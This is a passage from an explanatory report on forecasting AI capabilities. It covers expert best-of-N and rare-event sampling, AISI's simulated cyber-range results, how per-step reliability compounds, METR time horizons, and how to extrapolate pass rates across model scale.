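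The error in expert best-of-N comes from how it accounts for the expert. Højmark and colleagues compare the method to importance sampling, the reweighting technique that Wu and Hilton tried on rare outputs. The correct weight is p/q, where p is the probability of a message when the model works alone and q is its probability when the expert chooses. If nearly every message the model writes would make progress, the expert changes almost nothing and the weight should be close to 1, but the method's formula never gives more than ½.

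The formula is nearly right on hard steps but badly wrong on easy ones, and most long tasks contain many easy steps. Suppose a share s of the model's messages would make progress, the messages are in random order and the list is as long as needed. The average weight is then 8.3% when s is 10%, 31% when s is 50% and 47% when s is 90%.

A correction factor can't solve this. As Højmark and colleagues point out, an evaluator could keep adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task. Each step adds at least a bit without making the task noticeably harder, so eventually the easy task has as many bits as a hard one. No formula based only on the number of bits could give the right pass rate for both.

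The bits might still be useful for comparing successive models on one fixed task, without converting them to a pass rate. Højmark and colleagues tried only one model per task, so they did not test this. A forecaster would first need to make the models' messages comparable, because a model that does more in each message needs fewer steps, so its total in bits is lower even when it is no closer to finishing alone.

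### Remedies from rare-event sampling

Engineers and physicists have long estimated the chance of events too rare to simulate directly, such as the failure of a structure. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods from those fields, such as weighted ensemble sampling. In that method, milestones determine where computation is used, but not which runs count as successes.

For example, suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 1%, and five of them pass the first milestone. The evaluator copies each of the five 20 times, including its files and conversation, and gives each copy a weight of 0.05%. The other 95 runs continue with their full weight. If 4 of the 100 copies finish the task, they contribute 0.2%. If one of the other 95 runs finishes by a different route, it adds 1%, for a total of 1.2%. The milestone method would have counted only the 0.2%.

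The weights always add up to 100%, so a poor choice of milestones makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method works only if the evaluator can copy the whole state of a run, which is easy for a simulated computer and impossible for a task that involves real people or websites. Højmark and colleagues proposed the method as future work and did not try it on agents.

### The 32-step network attack

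The best-known recent example of a step count is AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from scanning the network to taking it over. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

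The step counts did give a warning, because they showed that Opus 4.6 could do half of the attack while every model's completion score was still zero. They did not show how soon a model would finish it, because an average of 16 steps can come from one very hard step in the middle or from many moderately hard ones. A slightly better model might finish the attack in the first case but stop two steps later in the second.

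The Mythos Preview results look more like the first case. The model's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the increase in the average came from the complete runs. Ten runs per model are too few to be sure of this, and the averages don't show where the unfinished runs stopped.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder, a news site, had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The difference matters little, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with pass rates from about 7% to 65%. AISI did not estimate a trend from its network simulations, because it had only two.

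AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, shows a different weakness of step counts. The attack targets equipment that runs industrial plants, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in an earlier part involving office computers. AISI noted that this failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, the newer version finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Starting runs from a prepared state beyond the office network, as in the milestone method, could have measured the model's performance on the later steps in April.

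AISI's July comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has another ambiguous case. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall may come from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble planning and carrying out a long task. The forecast depends on the cause, because a model that lacks one technique may need only that technique to continue, while one that loses track of long tasks may stall again a few steps later.

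### When nobody knows the steps in advance

AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route through it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

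A simulation with no planned route is more realistic, but it gives evaluators no fixed list of steps to count until some model finishes it. They can list milestones that seem necessary, but models may find a way around them. This happened in Zero Energy, partly because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). If an evaluator had made "take over an outer machine" the first milestone, the product would have included a stage that the models could skip.

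The mistake also gave the models unintended help, so their scores are not quite evidence about an attacker who starts outside the network. The models also ran with their safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same test still indicate that the newer models had improved a great deal.

### Comparing partial and complete scores

A partial-credit score of 50% is different from a pass rate of 50%. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed 50% of the steps and 0% of the attacks, and Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps and 30% of the attacks. Comparing one model's step score with another's completion score can make either model look far better than it is.

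The mistake is easy to make because the two kinds of score often share a scale from 0 to 1. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares models on seven benchmarks. Five use pass/fail scores. The other two are The Last Ones, which is scored by the share of steps completed, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On one chart, a curve at 0.5 means that an agent solved half of the hacking challenges, and on the next it means that an agent completed half the steps of a single attack. The paper labels the difference, but the label is easily lost when someone copies the numbers into a table.

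Step counts also depend on how many tokens the agent may use. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. AISI tested some older models only up to 10 million. Comparing their final scores with those of newer models would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a comparison at a small budget can understate the improvement.

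The help available during a run needs the same care. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran every model under two conditions: the program either reported whether each submitted answer was correct or only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, because the agent could keep searching after a wrong answer. In the network attack, the program gave agents feedback about whether they had finished the task, but not about partial progress. If only some models in a series received such feedback, the scores would therefore combine two different measurements, even if every score counted the same steps.

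## How per-step reliability and combined skills produce sharp jumps

A small gain in reliability at each step could explain why Mythos Preview sometimes finished AISI's network attack while Opus 4.6, on average, got only halfway. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo multiplied probabilities over the tokens of an answer, but a step can also be a calculation, a command or an edit to a file. If a task has n independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt, then

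P(task) = p^n

On a 50-step task, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 0.5% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose each model in a series makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before:

| Error rate per step | Success at 1 step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
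| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 99.4% | 94% | 73% |

The single-step score seems to level off, while the score on the 50-step task stays near zero for two models and then rises sharply.

Taking logarithms gives ln P(task) = n ln p, so a small relative gain in p produces a relative gain about n times as large in the success rate. With n = 50 steps, raising p by a factor of 1.001 multiplies the success rate by about 1.05. Larger gains compound to more than n times their size, so raising p by 10%, from 0.90 to 0.99, multiplies the success rate by about 117.

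Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can finish with a success rate of s:

n = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, this is 7 steps at p = 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. To go from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, p has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Each doubling takes a smaller increase in p than the last, so progress can appear to slow on a test of short tasks while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling.

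The same sensitivity makes forecasting hard. If the true p is 98%, a forecaster needs about 3,000 graded steps to measure it to within half a percentage point, and the resulting forecast for a 50-step task still ranges from 28% to 47%.

### Skills that a task needs all at once

The same multiplication applies to tasks that need several skills together rather than a long chain of steps. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed this in small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. They trained a model on some of the eight combinations and tested whether it could generate the others. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training image in at least two properties.

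Classifiers estimated the probability that each generated image had the right shape, colour and size. The average of the three probabilities rose smoothly during training, while their product stayed low and then jumped around the 40th pass through the data. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the 4th pass, but the training images were mostly red, and it learned to make this combination blue only near the end. Someone tracking only the average would have seen steady progress while the model still couldn't make the correct image.

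Okawa and colleagues defined success as the product of the accuracies on each attribute, such as color and shape, so part of the suddenness comes from their scoring rule. The rule is reasonable, because a red triangle is wrong if the request was for a blue one. They warn against applying the results directly to large models, and they plot results against training time rather than model size.

Their toy calculation helps to explain why combinations come late. If a model has a chance q of learning each of k independent skills in any time step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

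(1 − (1 − q)^t)^k

With q = 1%, the chance of having a single skill reaches 50% after 69 steps. If a task needs ten skills, the chance of having them all is only 0.1% at that point and doesn't reach 50% until about step 270. For a hundred skills, it takes about 500 steps. The number of steps needed for a 50% chance therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of skills.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the scaling law for pretraining loss. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes a random set of skills, and that comprehension questions can test whether a model understood it. A model's competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that need both. They also assume that mistakes on the questions track the avoidable loss, the part above L₀. This avoidable loss roughly halves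 when parameter count and training text both grow tenfold.

Their argument for pairs joins texts together two at a time and counts a mistake on either as a mistake on the joined text. A model that fails 10% of the single texts fails at most 20% of the joined ones. A tenfold scale-up halves the avoidable loss, so the larger model fails 5% of single texts and at most 10% of joined ones, which is the smaller model's failure rate on single texts. The theory therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills that it guaranteed the smaller model on single skills. Another tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee to sets of four.

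These are lower bounds, so real models could combine skills sooner. The theory also implies that models can combine skills that never appeared together in their training data. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far too many for the data to contain. *Skill-Mix* (2023), a family of tests for combined skills, draws on this implication.

The theory gives a forecaster the rough spacing but not a date, because it doesn't identify the skills a given task needs and, according to Arora and Goyal, can't predict how fast the loss will fall within a specialised field such as mathematics. The spacing agrees with the p^n formula, in which halving the error rate per step lets a model complete about twice as many steps with the same success rate.

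### Counting steps in language models

Sinha and colleagues tested the multiplication directly. They gave language models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so the models could fail only in execution.

All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models clearly lasted longer than smaller ones, but first-step accuracy was useless as a proxy for this because it had already reached its ceiling.

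Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, every one of these models did worse, whatever its size. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to continue the pattern in its context, including a pattern of errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

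A second test gave the models all the words in one turn and measured the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. Under the p^n formula, those lengths correspond to about one mistake in 9,750 steps and one in 1,900. On a test of single steps, the models would have scored 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that few benchmarks could detect.

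The task is artificial, and the researchers say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for succeeding at long real tasks. It has only one correct route, and a model that makes a mistake and later repairs it gets no credit.

### Why multi-step tasks fall behind a single-step law

If every step follows the scaling law that Hu and colleagues used for pass rates, exp(−cN^(−α)), then n identical steps follow exp(−ncN^(−α)). On the ln(−ln P) scale, this is the same straight line, moved up. To reach the same success rate on n steps as on one, the model must have n^(1/α) times as many parameters. With α = 0.3, a task twice as long needs a model about ten times larger, and a 50-step task needs one about 460,000 times larger. So a skill can be common in small models while a long task that requires only that skill seems out of reach. The second figure is not a forecast, because developers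 also improve reliability in other ways, such as training models to reason.

Steps rarely improve at the same speed. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the law with its own constants, the whole task improves more slowly than any straight line fitted to its early results would predict. The slope of the task's line at any model size is an average of the steps' exponents, weighted by how much each step still contributes to failure. In small models, steps that improve quickly may cause most of the failures, so the slope is steep. Larger models have nearly solved those steps, so their remaining failures come from the steps that improve slowly, and the slope is shallower. If all the exponents are equal, the line stays straight.

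In this made-up example, step A has c = 8 and α = 0.5, step B has c = 2 and α = 0.2, and N is in units of 100 million parameters.

| Parameters | Step A | Step B | Both steps | Forecast from the first two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.03% | 14% | 0.005% | (used in fit) |
| 1 billion | 8% | 28% | 2.3% | (used in fit) |
| 10 billion | 45% | 45% | 20% | 24% |
| 100 billion | 78% | 60% | 47% | 58% |
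| 1 trillion | 92% | 73% | 67% | 81% |

The forecast is only a little high at first, and the gap grows as the slow step takes over.

Multi-step tasks, the standard explanation for sudden jumps, slow down only relative to a straight line on the ln(−ln P) scale. On an ordinary chart, the rate of success on both steps together still rises from almost nothing to 20% and then 47%, which looks like an emergent ability. Hu and colleagues note that tasks that follow the law, fall behind it or run ahead of it all look roughly exponential when their scores first become noticeable. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the sharpness of an accuracy curve whether a fitted line will come out too high or too low.

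The theorem has little direct evidence behind it. Hu and colleagues measured eight in-context learning tasks, and one of them, reversing a list of letters, slowed down slightly. They suggest this may be because the task takes several steps, but the smallest models never passed it, so the curve is based on few points.

### When the steps are not independent

Under the p^n formula, one mistake fails the whole task. In practice, an agent can often notice that a program has crashed and fix it. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, 90% accuracy per step has the same effect as 99%, and success on 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 60%. A model's success rate on long tasks could therefore jump once it learns to check its work, even if it gets no better at individual steps, and a proxy that measures only first tries would not show the change.

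The average accuracy per step can mislead too. For 50 steps that average 98%, the formula gives a 36% success rate. If one step has a 10% pass rate and the other 49 have 99.8%, the average is the same but the task succeeds only 9% of the time. Differences between runs have the opposite effect, making the success rate higher than the formula gives. Suppose the agent understands the task in half of its runs and gets 99.9% of the steps right, and misunderstands it in the other half and gets 96.1% right. The average is again 98%, but 54% of the runs succeed, because the mistakes are concentrated in runs that would fail anyway. Milestone products, which also multiply pass rates, have the same weakness.

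### A check against measured time horizons

The best data on how success rates fall as tasks get longer are on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR publishes its tests of AI agents. METR measures how long skilled people take to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of each agent's success rate against that time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than how long the agent works.

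*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need to do it. This is the p^n formula with minutes as steps. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

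The prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested in late 2025. METR (2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's fitted curve crossed 80% at 27 minutes. At a constant rate, the model would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, but the fitted curve puts failures at 20%.

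Measurement error is part of the explanation. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the lower end would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the 27-minute estimate. But that estimate also has error, and the errors in the two horizons aren't independent.

METR's curve has only two constants, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model does unusually well on very long tasks, the curve flattens and crosses 80% at a shorter length. METR acknowledges that improving on hard tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon. By one commentator's count, Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours and about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. A curve that falls steadily with length can't fit that pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate instead dropped abruptly, from about 60% on tasks lasting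 1 to 2 hours to zero on those lasting 2 to 4, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

Differences between tasks may explain most of the rest. Ord points out that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the combined curve will make the failure rate appear to fall with task length, even if the rate is constant within every task. A mixture of two kinds of task can reproduce the Opus 4.5 figures. If 30% of tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and 70% have one of 10 hours, overall success is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes.

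METR found that an agent's reliability varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs would succeed on only 1.6% of tasks and all six would fail on another 1.6%. Retrying would help the agent on tasks with mixed results but do little on those it always fails.

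The failure rate could also fall during a single task, if an agent that gets through the first few minutes has understood the problem. A Weibull curve allows for this with a parameter κ, which is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. When the curve is fitted to METR's data, κ is below 1 for every AI model tested and lower still for people. Ord, who proposed the constant rate, has since accepted that the rate falls. But the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve, and overall success rates can't distinguish a falling rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the chain of steps and treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. It claims to explain the data about as well as Ord's account.

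Newer figures still show a gap between the measured 80% horizon and the one a constant failure rate would predict. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes. The February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, where a constant failure rate would predict 4 hours 40 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve's constants from taking extreme values. Regularisation can make a curve too flat, so the mistake may have exaggerated the gap. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May with a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

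The choice of curve matters most when a model must have a high success rate to be usable. Opus 4.5's original figures imply a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes under a constant failure rate, but about 7 seconds under METR's logistic curve. METR considers 99% horizons impossible to estimate with its current data. It would need around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken, because no model could score above 98% if 2% were broken.

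## Extrapolating a proxy and converting it back to a pass rate

The choice of curve matters as much for forecasts across model size as it does for METR's 99% horizons. Suppose a model of size 1 passes a task in 0.01% of attempts and a model of size 10 passes in 1%. Size here means the number of parameters in some fixed unit. A developer plans a model of size 100, and the usable threshold is a pass rate of 50%. At least three simple curves pass exactly through both measurements:

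- **The log(−log) law**, P = exp(−cN^(−α)), which Hu and colleagues derived for pass rates. Here −ln P halves with each tenfold increase in size, from 9.21 to 4.61.
- **A logistic curve in log size.** The log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), rise by 4.62 with each tenfold increase, from −9.21 to −4.60.
- **A power law**, P = aN². The pass rate grows a hundredfold with each tenfold increase.

| Size | log(−log) law | Logistic curve | Power law |
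|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 10 (measured) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 30 | 3.7% | 8.4% | 9% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 20% | 25% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 99% | impossible |

The power law reaches the usable threshold at size 71, the logistic curve at 99 and the log(−log) law at about 5,400. The developer can therefore fit the small models perfectly and still not know whether the planned model will be useful or whether they need a model more than fifty times larger.

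The logistic curve and the power law are almost identical at low pass rates because P / (1 − P) is nearly equal to P when P is small. They differ noticeably only at pass rates above about 10%, so no amount of data from much weaker models would be enough to distinguish them.

### What a third model can settle

Testing a model of size 30 would distinguish the log(−log) law from the other two curves. About 500 attempts are enough to tell 3.7% from 8.4%, if sampling noise is the only source of error. Telling the logistic curve from the power law would take around 20,000 attempts at that size, but about 700 at size 50.

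The third model could also be smaller. At size 0.1, the log(−log) law predicts one pass in 100 million attempts and the other curves predict one in a million. With 3 million attempts, the forecaster would expect three passes under the other curves and almost certainly none under the log(−log) law. The model would take little compute to train, but the test only works on a task that models can't pass by luck.

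Differences between training runs make this harder. If retraining the size-30 model could double or halve its pass rate, a single result of 6% would fit any of the three curves. Measuring several models over a wide range of sizes is better than measuring one model very precisely.

### Parameters, compute or loss

A forecaster can plot pass rates against parameters, training compute or pretraining loss. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. If every model in the series gets 20 tokens per parameter, a tenfold increase in parameters means a hundredfold increase in compute. Switching from parameters to compute then halves α from 0.30 to 0.15 and leaves the forecast unchanged.

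The choice between parameters and compute as the scale matters when the planned model isn't trained in the same way as the smaller ones. Suppose the developer trains the size-100 model on only as much text as the size-10 model. The log(−log) law still predicts 10% if it is extrapolated in parameters. If it is extrapolated in compute, it predicts 3.9%, because training the new model takes only as much compute as training a size-32 model normally.

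In their experiments on the Pythia models, Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a formula with separate terms for parameters N and tokens D:

−ln(pass rate) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ

Here E is the error that would remain at any scale. In the example, suppose E is zero, β and γ are both 0.30, and the parameter and text terms each contribute half of the 4.61 at size 10. Ten times more parameters halve the parameter term and leave the text term unchanged, so −ln P is 1.15 + 2.30 = 3.45 and the pass rate is 3.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this formula reduces to the one in compute alone if the developer always divides compute between parameters and text in the best way. The formula with separate terms fitted the existing models more closely but did not clearly improve forecasts of the largest one.

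Pretraining loss can put models trained on different amounts of text on one scale, since models with the same loss tend to get similar task scores. The forecaster then has to predict the planned model's loss before predicting its score. The result also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting the same task scores against loss measured on different texts. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text reversed which group seemed better.

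The small models must be trained with the same recipe as the planned one. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series only on C4, its models did no better than chance on the code and mathematics tests on which the main series had some success. Public models seldom meet this requirement. Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia because they knew of no other public family with a wide range of sizes, enough saved checkpoints and known amounts of training text.

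### Floors and ceilings

The three curves start at zero, so a task that a model can pass by guessing needs a correction first. If P is the measured score and g is the guess rate, the corrected score is

P′ = (P − g) / (1 − g)

On a four-option test, the two small models in the example would both score too close to 25% to tell apart, so the forecaster would need a proxy.

The guess rate can differ from one divided by the number of options. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. They got 29.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that mostly have four options. With a guess rate of 25%, those tiny models would have a corrected score of 5.6%, so a curve would start above zero even though the models are probably only guessing.

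The ceiling on the pass rate is harder to estimate. In the formulas that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted, it is e^(−E). For one attempt at a GSM8K problem, the compute formula gave an E of about 2, and the formula with separate terms gave 3.9. These values imply that no Pythia-style model, however large, would pass more than about 14% of the time under the first formula or 2% under the second. The models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on data with more mathematics reached roughly 58%, judging by the absolute and relative errors they report. The low ceilings may reflect Pythia's training data, or the difficulty of estimating a ceiling from models far below it.

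In the example, a ceiling of 50% would lower the log(−log) forecast at size 100 only from 10% to 8.3%. But the model would never cross the usable threshold, and two measurements aren't enough to tell whether such a ceiling exists.

Krajewski and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% and fitted the log(−log) law to corrected scores, using compute as the measure of scale. They also fitted a more flexible curve with six constants, whose slope can change partway. The flexible curve fitted the smaller models better, but its average error on larger ones was about the same, so a closer fit to small models is a poor reason to prefer a more complicated curve.

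### From the proxy to the pass rate

If the small models never pass, the forecaster has to extrapolate a proxy and convert the result to a pass rate. Suppose the proxy is the loss on a reference solution, summed over its tokens, and this loss is 18.4 at size 1 and 9.2 at size 10. A curve through these values predicts 4.6 at size 100. If −ln(pass rate) is half the loss, the predicted pass rate at size 100 is e^(−2.3), or 10%.

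The factor of one half has to be estimated from observed passes, which requires finding questions or models that already pass. With the same loss forecast, a factor of 0.25 would give a pass rate of 32%, and a factor of 0.75 would give 3.2%. More reference solutions would not identify the right factor.

The usual workaround is to learn the conversion on easier questions, as Hu and colleagues did for their hardest problems. Their conversion factors differed more than fourfold between tasks. Even within one task, the easy questions may not be representative of the harder ones. A question with many acceptable solutions is easier to pass than one would expect from the loss on its reference solution, and such questions are more likely to be among those a small model passes. A conversion learned from the questions a small model passes would therefore make the forecast for harder questions too high.

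The forecaster can partly test for this by learning the factor on questions with pass rates above, say, 10% and using it to predict pass rates on questions between 0.1% and 10%. If the errors grow as the questions get harder, the conversion probably won't hold for questions with no passes. The forecaster could also take the conversion from a larger model that already passes, but that conversion may reflect the larger model's training more than the task.

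Even a flexible conversion curve can match the accuracy of every weak model and still be wrong about the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, which matters most for a forecast. For their two-step forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a logistic curve from loss to accuracy, with separate constants for its floor, height, steepness and midpoint. Models near the floor provide little information about the other three constants.

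### How often the curves hold

Lourie and colleagues checked how common regular curves are by reanalysing results for 46 tasks, including BoolQ, HellaSwag and tasks from BIG-Bench. Gadre and colleagues had published the results in 2024, using models of several sizes and training datasets. The reanalysis asked whether the score on each task followed

score = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the pretraining loss and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or followed an S-shaped jump.

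Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how well the formula described existing models. They did not hold out larger models to predict, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. Some of the 18 close fits might fail on a larger model, and a different curve might work for some of the S-shaped tasks. Patel and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper as finding that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably.

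An irregular curve can come from the test as well as from the models. The researchers compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate sets of experiments, which differed in model design, prompts and sometimes the number of answer options. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one set because the models in that set covered too narrow a range of losses. On SIQA, a test of social reasoning, one set had used software with incorrect answer labels, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

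Krajewski and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in December 2025. They fitted the log(−log) law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. The relative error was 0.6% on SciQ (science questions), 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP (programming problems).

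The reported 2% error in the comparison between the formula and two-step forecasts is lower, apparently because it covers only five multiple-choice benchmarks. The formula's errors on those five average exactly 2%. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about programming and mathematics, where a forecaster is more likely to start from a pass rate near zero.

The two papers' results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one carefully tuned recipe, chose popular benchmarks and dropped scores within 5 points of chance. Lourie and colleagues included many less common tasks and models trained on different data. Krajewski and colleagues also expect that tasks made up of several parts, like some in BIG-Bench, may improve in steps.

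Their forecasts also extrapolated less far than the example does. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, 6.7 times the compute means only about 2.6 times the parameters. Going from size 10 to size 100 takes a hundred times the compute, which was about the limit for useful forecasts of GSM8K scores in the Pythia experiments.

### Putting a range on the forecast

Suppose the size-1 model passed 20 of 200,000 attempts and the size-10 model passed 100 of 10,000. Under the log(−log) law, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 13% for the size-100 model's pass rate. This interval is too narrow because it assumes that the law is right and that another training run would give the same pass rates.

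If retraining the size-10 model could give a pass rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the forecast ranges from 5% to 19%. Allowing for the other two curves extends the upper end to 100%. The planned model will therefore probably pass at least 5% of the time and might be fully reliable. After a test at size 30, the forecaster could narrow the range by dropping the curves that no longer fit.

The range of forecasts also widens with distance from the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law for pretraining loss to several separate sets of 128 training runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed closely near the data and then spread apart, mostly because their estimates of the remaining loss L₀ differed. A forecaster can get a similar estimate of the spread by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to different samples of the models.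 Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of such intervals as a limitation of their own work.

An error that looks small on the formula's scale can also be larger in the pass rate. On GSM8K, the best compute forecasts by Schaeffer and colleagues for a single attempt missed −ln(pass rate) by about 10%. That error corresponds to a range of 7.9% to 12.6% around a pass rate of 10%, and 0.6% to 1.6% around a pass rate of 1%.

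### Testing the forecast

The most direct test is to predict the pass rate of a larger model that wasn't used to choose the proxy, the curve or the conversion. That model should be about as far beyond the fitted models as the target of the real forecast is. In the example, a test at size 15 would be too easy. The log(−log) law predicts 1.7% there and the other two curves predict about 2.2%, so all three could fit the result and still disagree completely about size 100.

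The intervals need testing on many tasks, since one correct forecast may be luck. If a forecaster gives 95% intervals for 40 tasks, about 38 should contain the result. If only 25 do, the intervals are too narrow, even if the average error is small.

A forecast should also beat a simple guess, such as assuming that the next model will score the same as the current largest one. When enough models score above chance to fit a curve directly from compute to the score, that curve is a better comparison for a forecast made through a proxy. The two-step forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues did not beat it.

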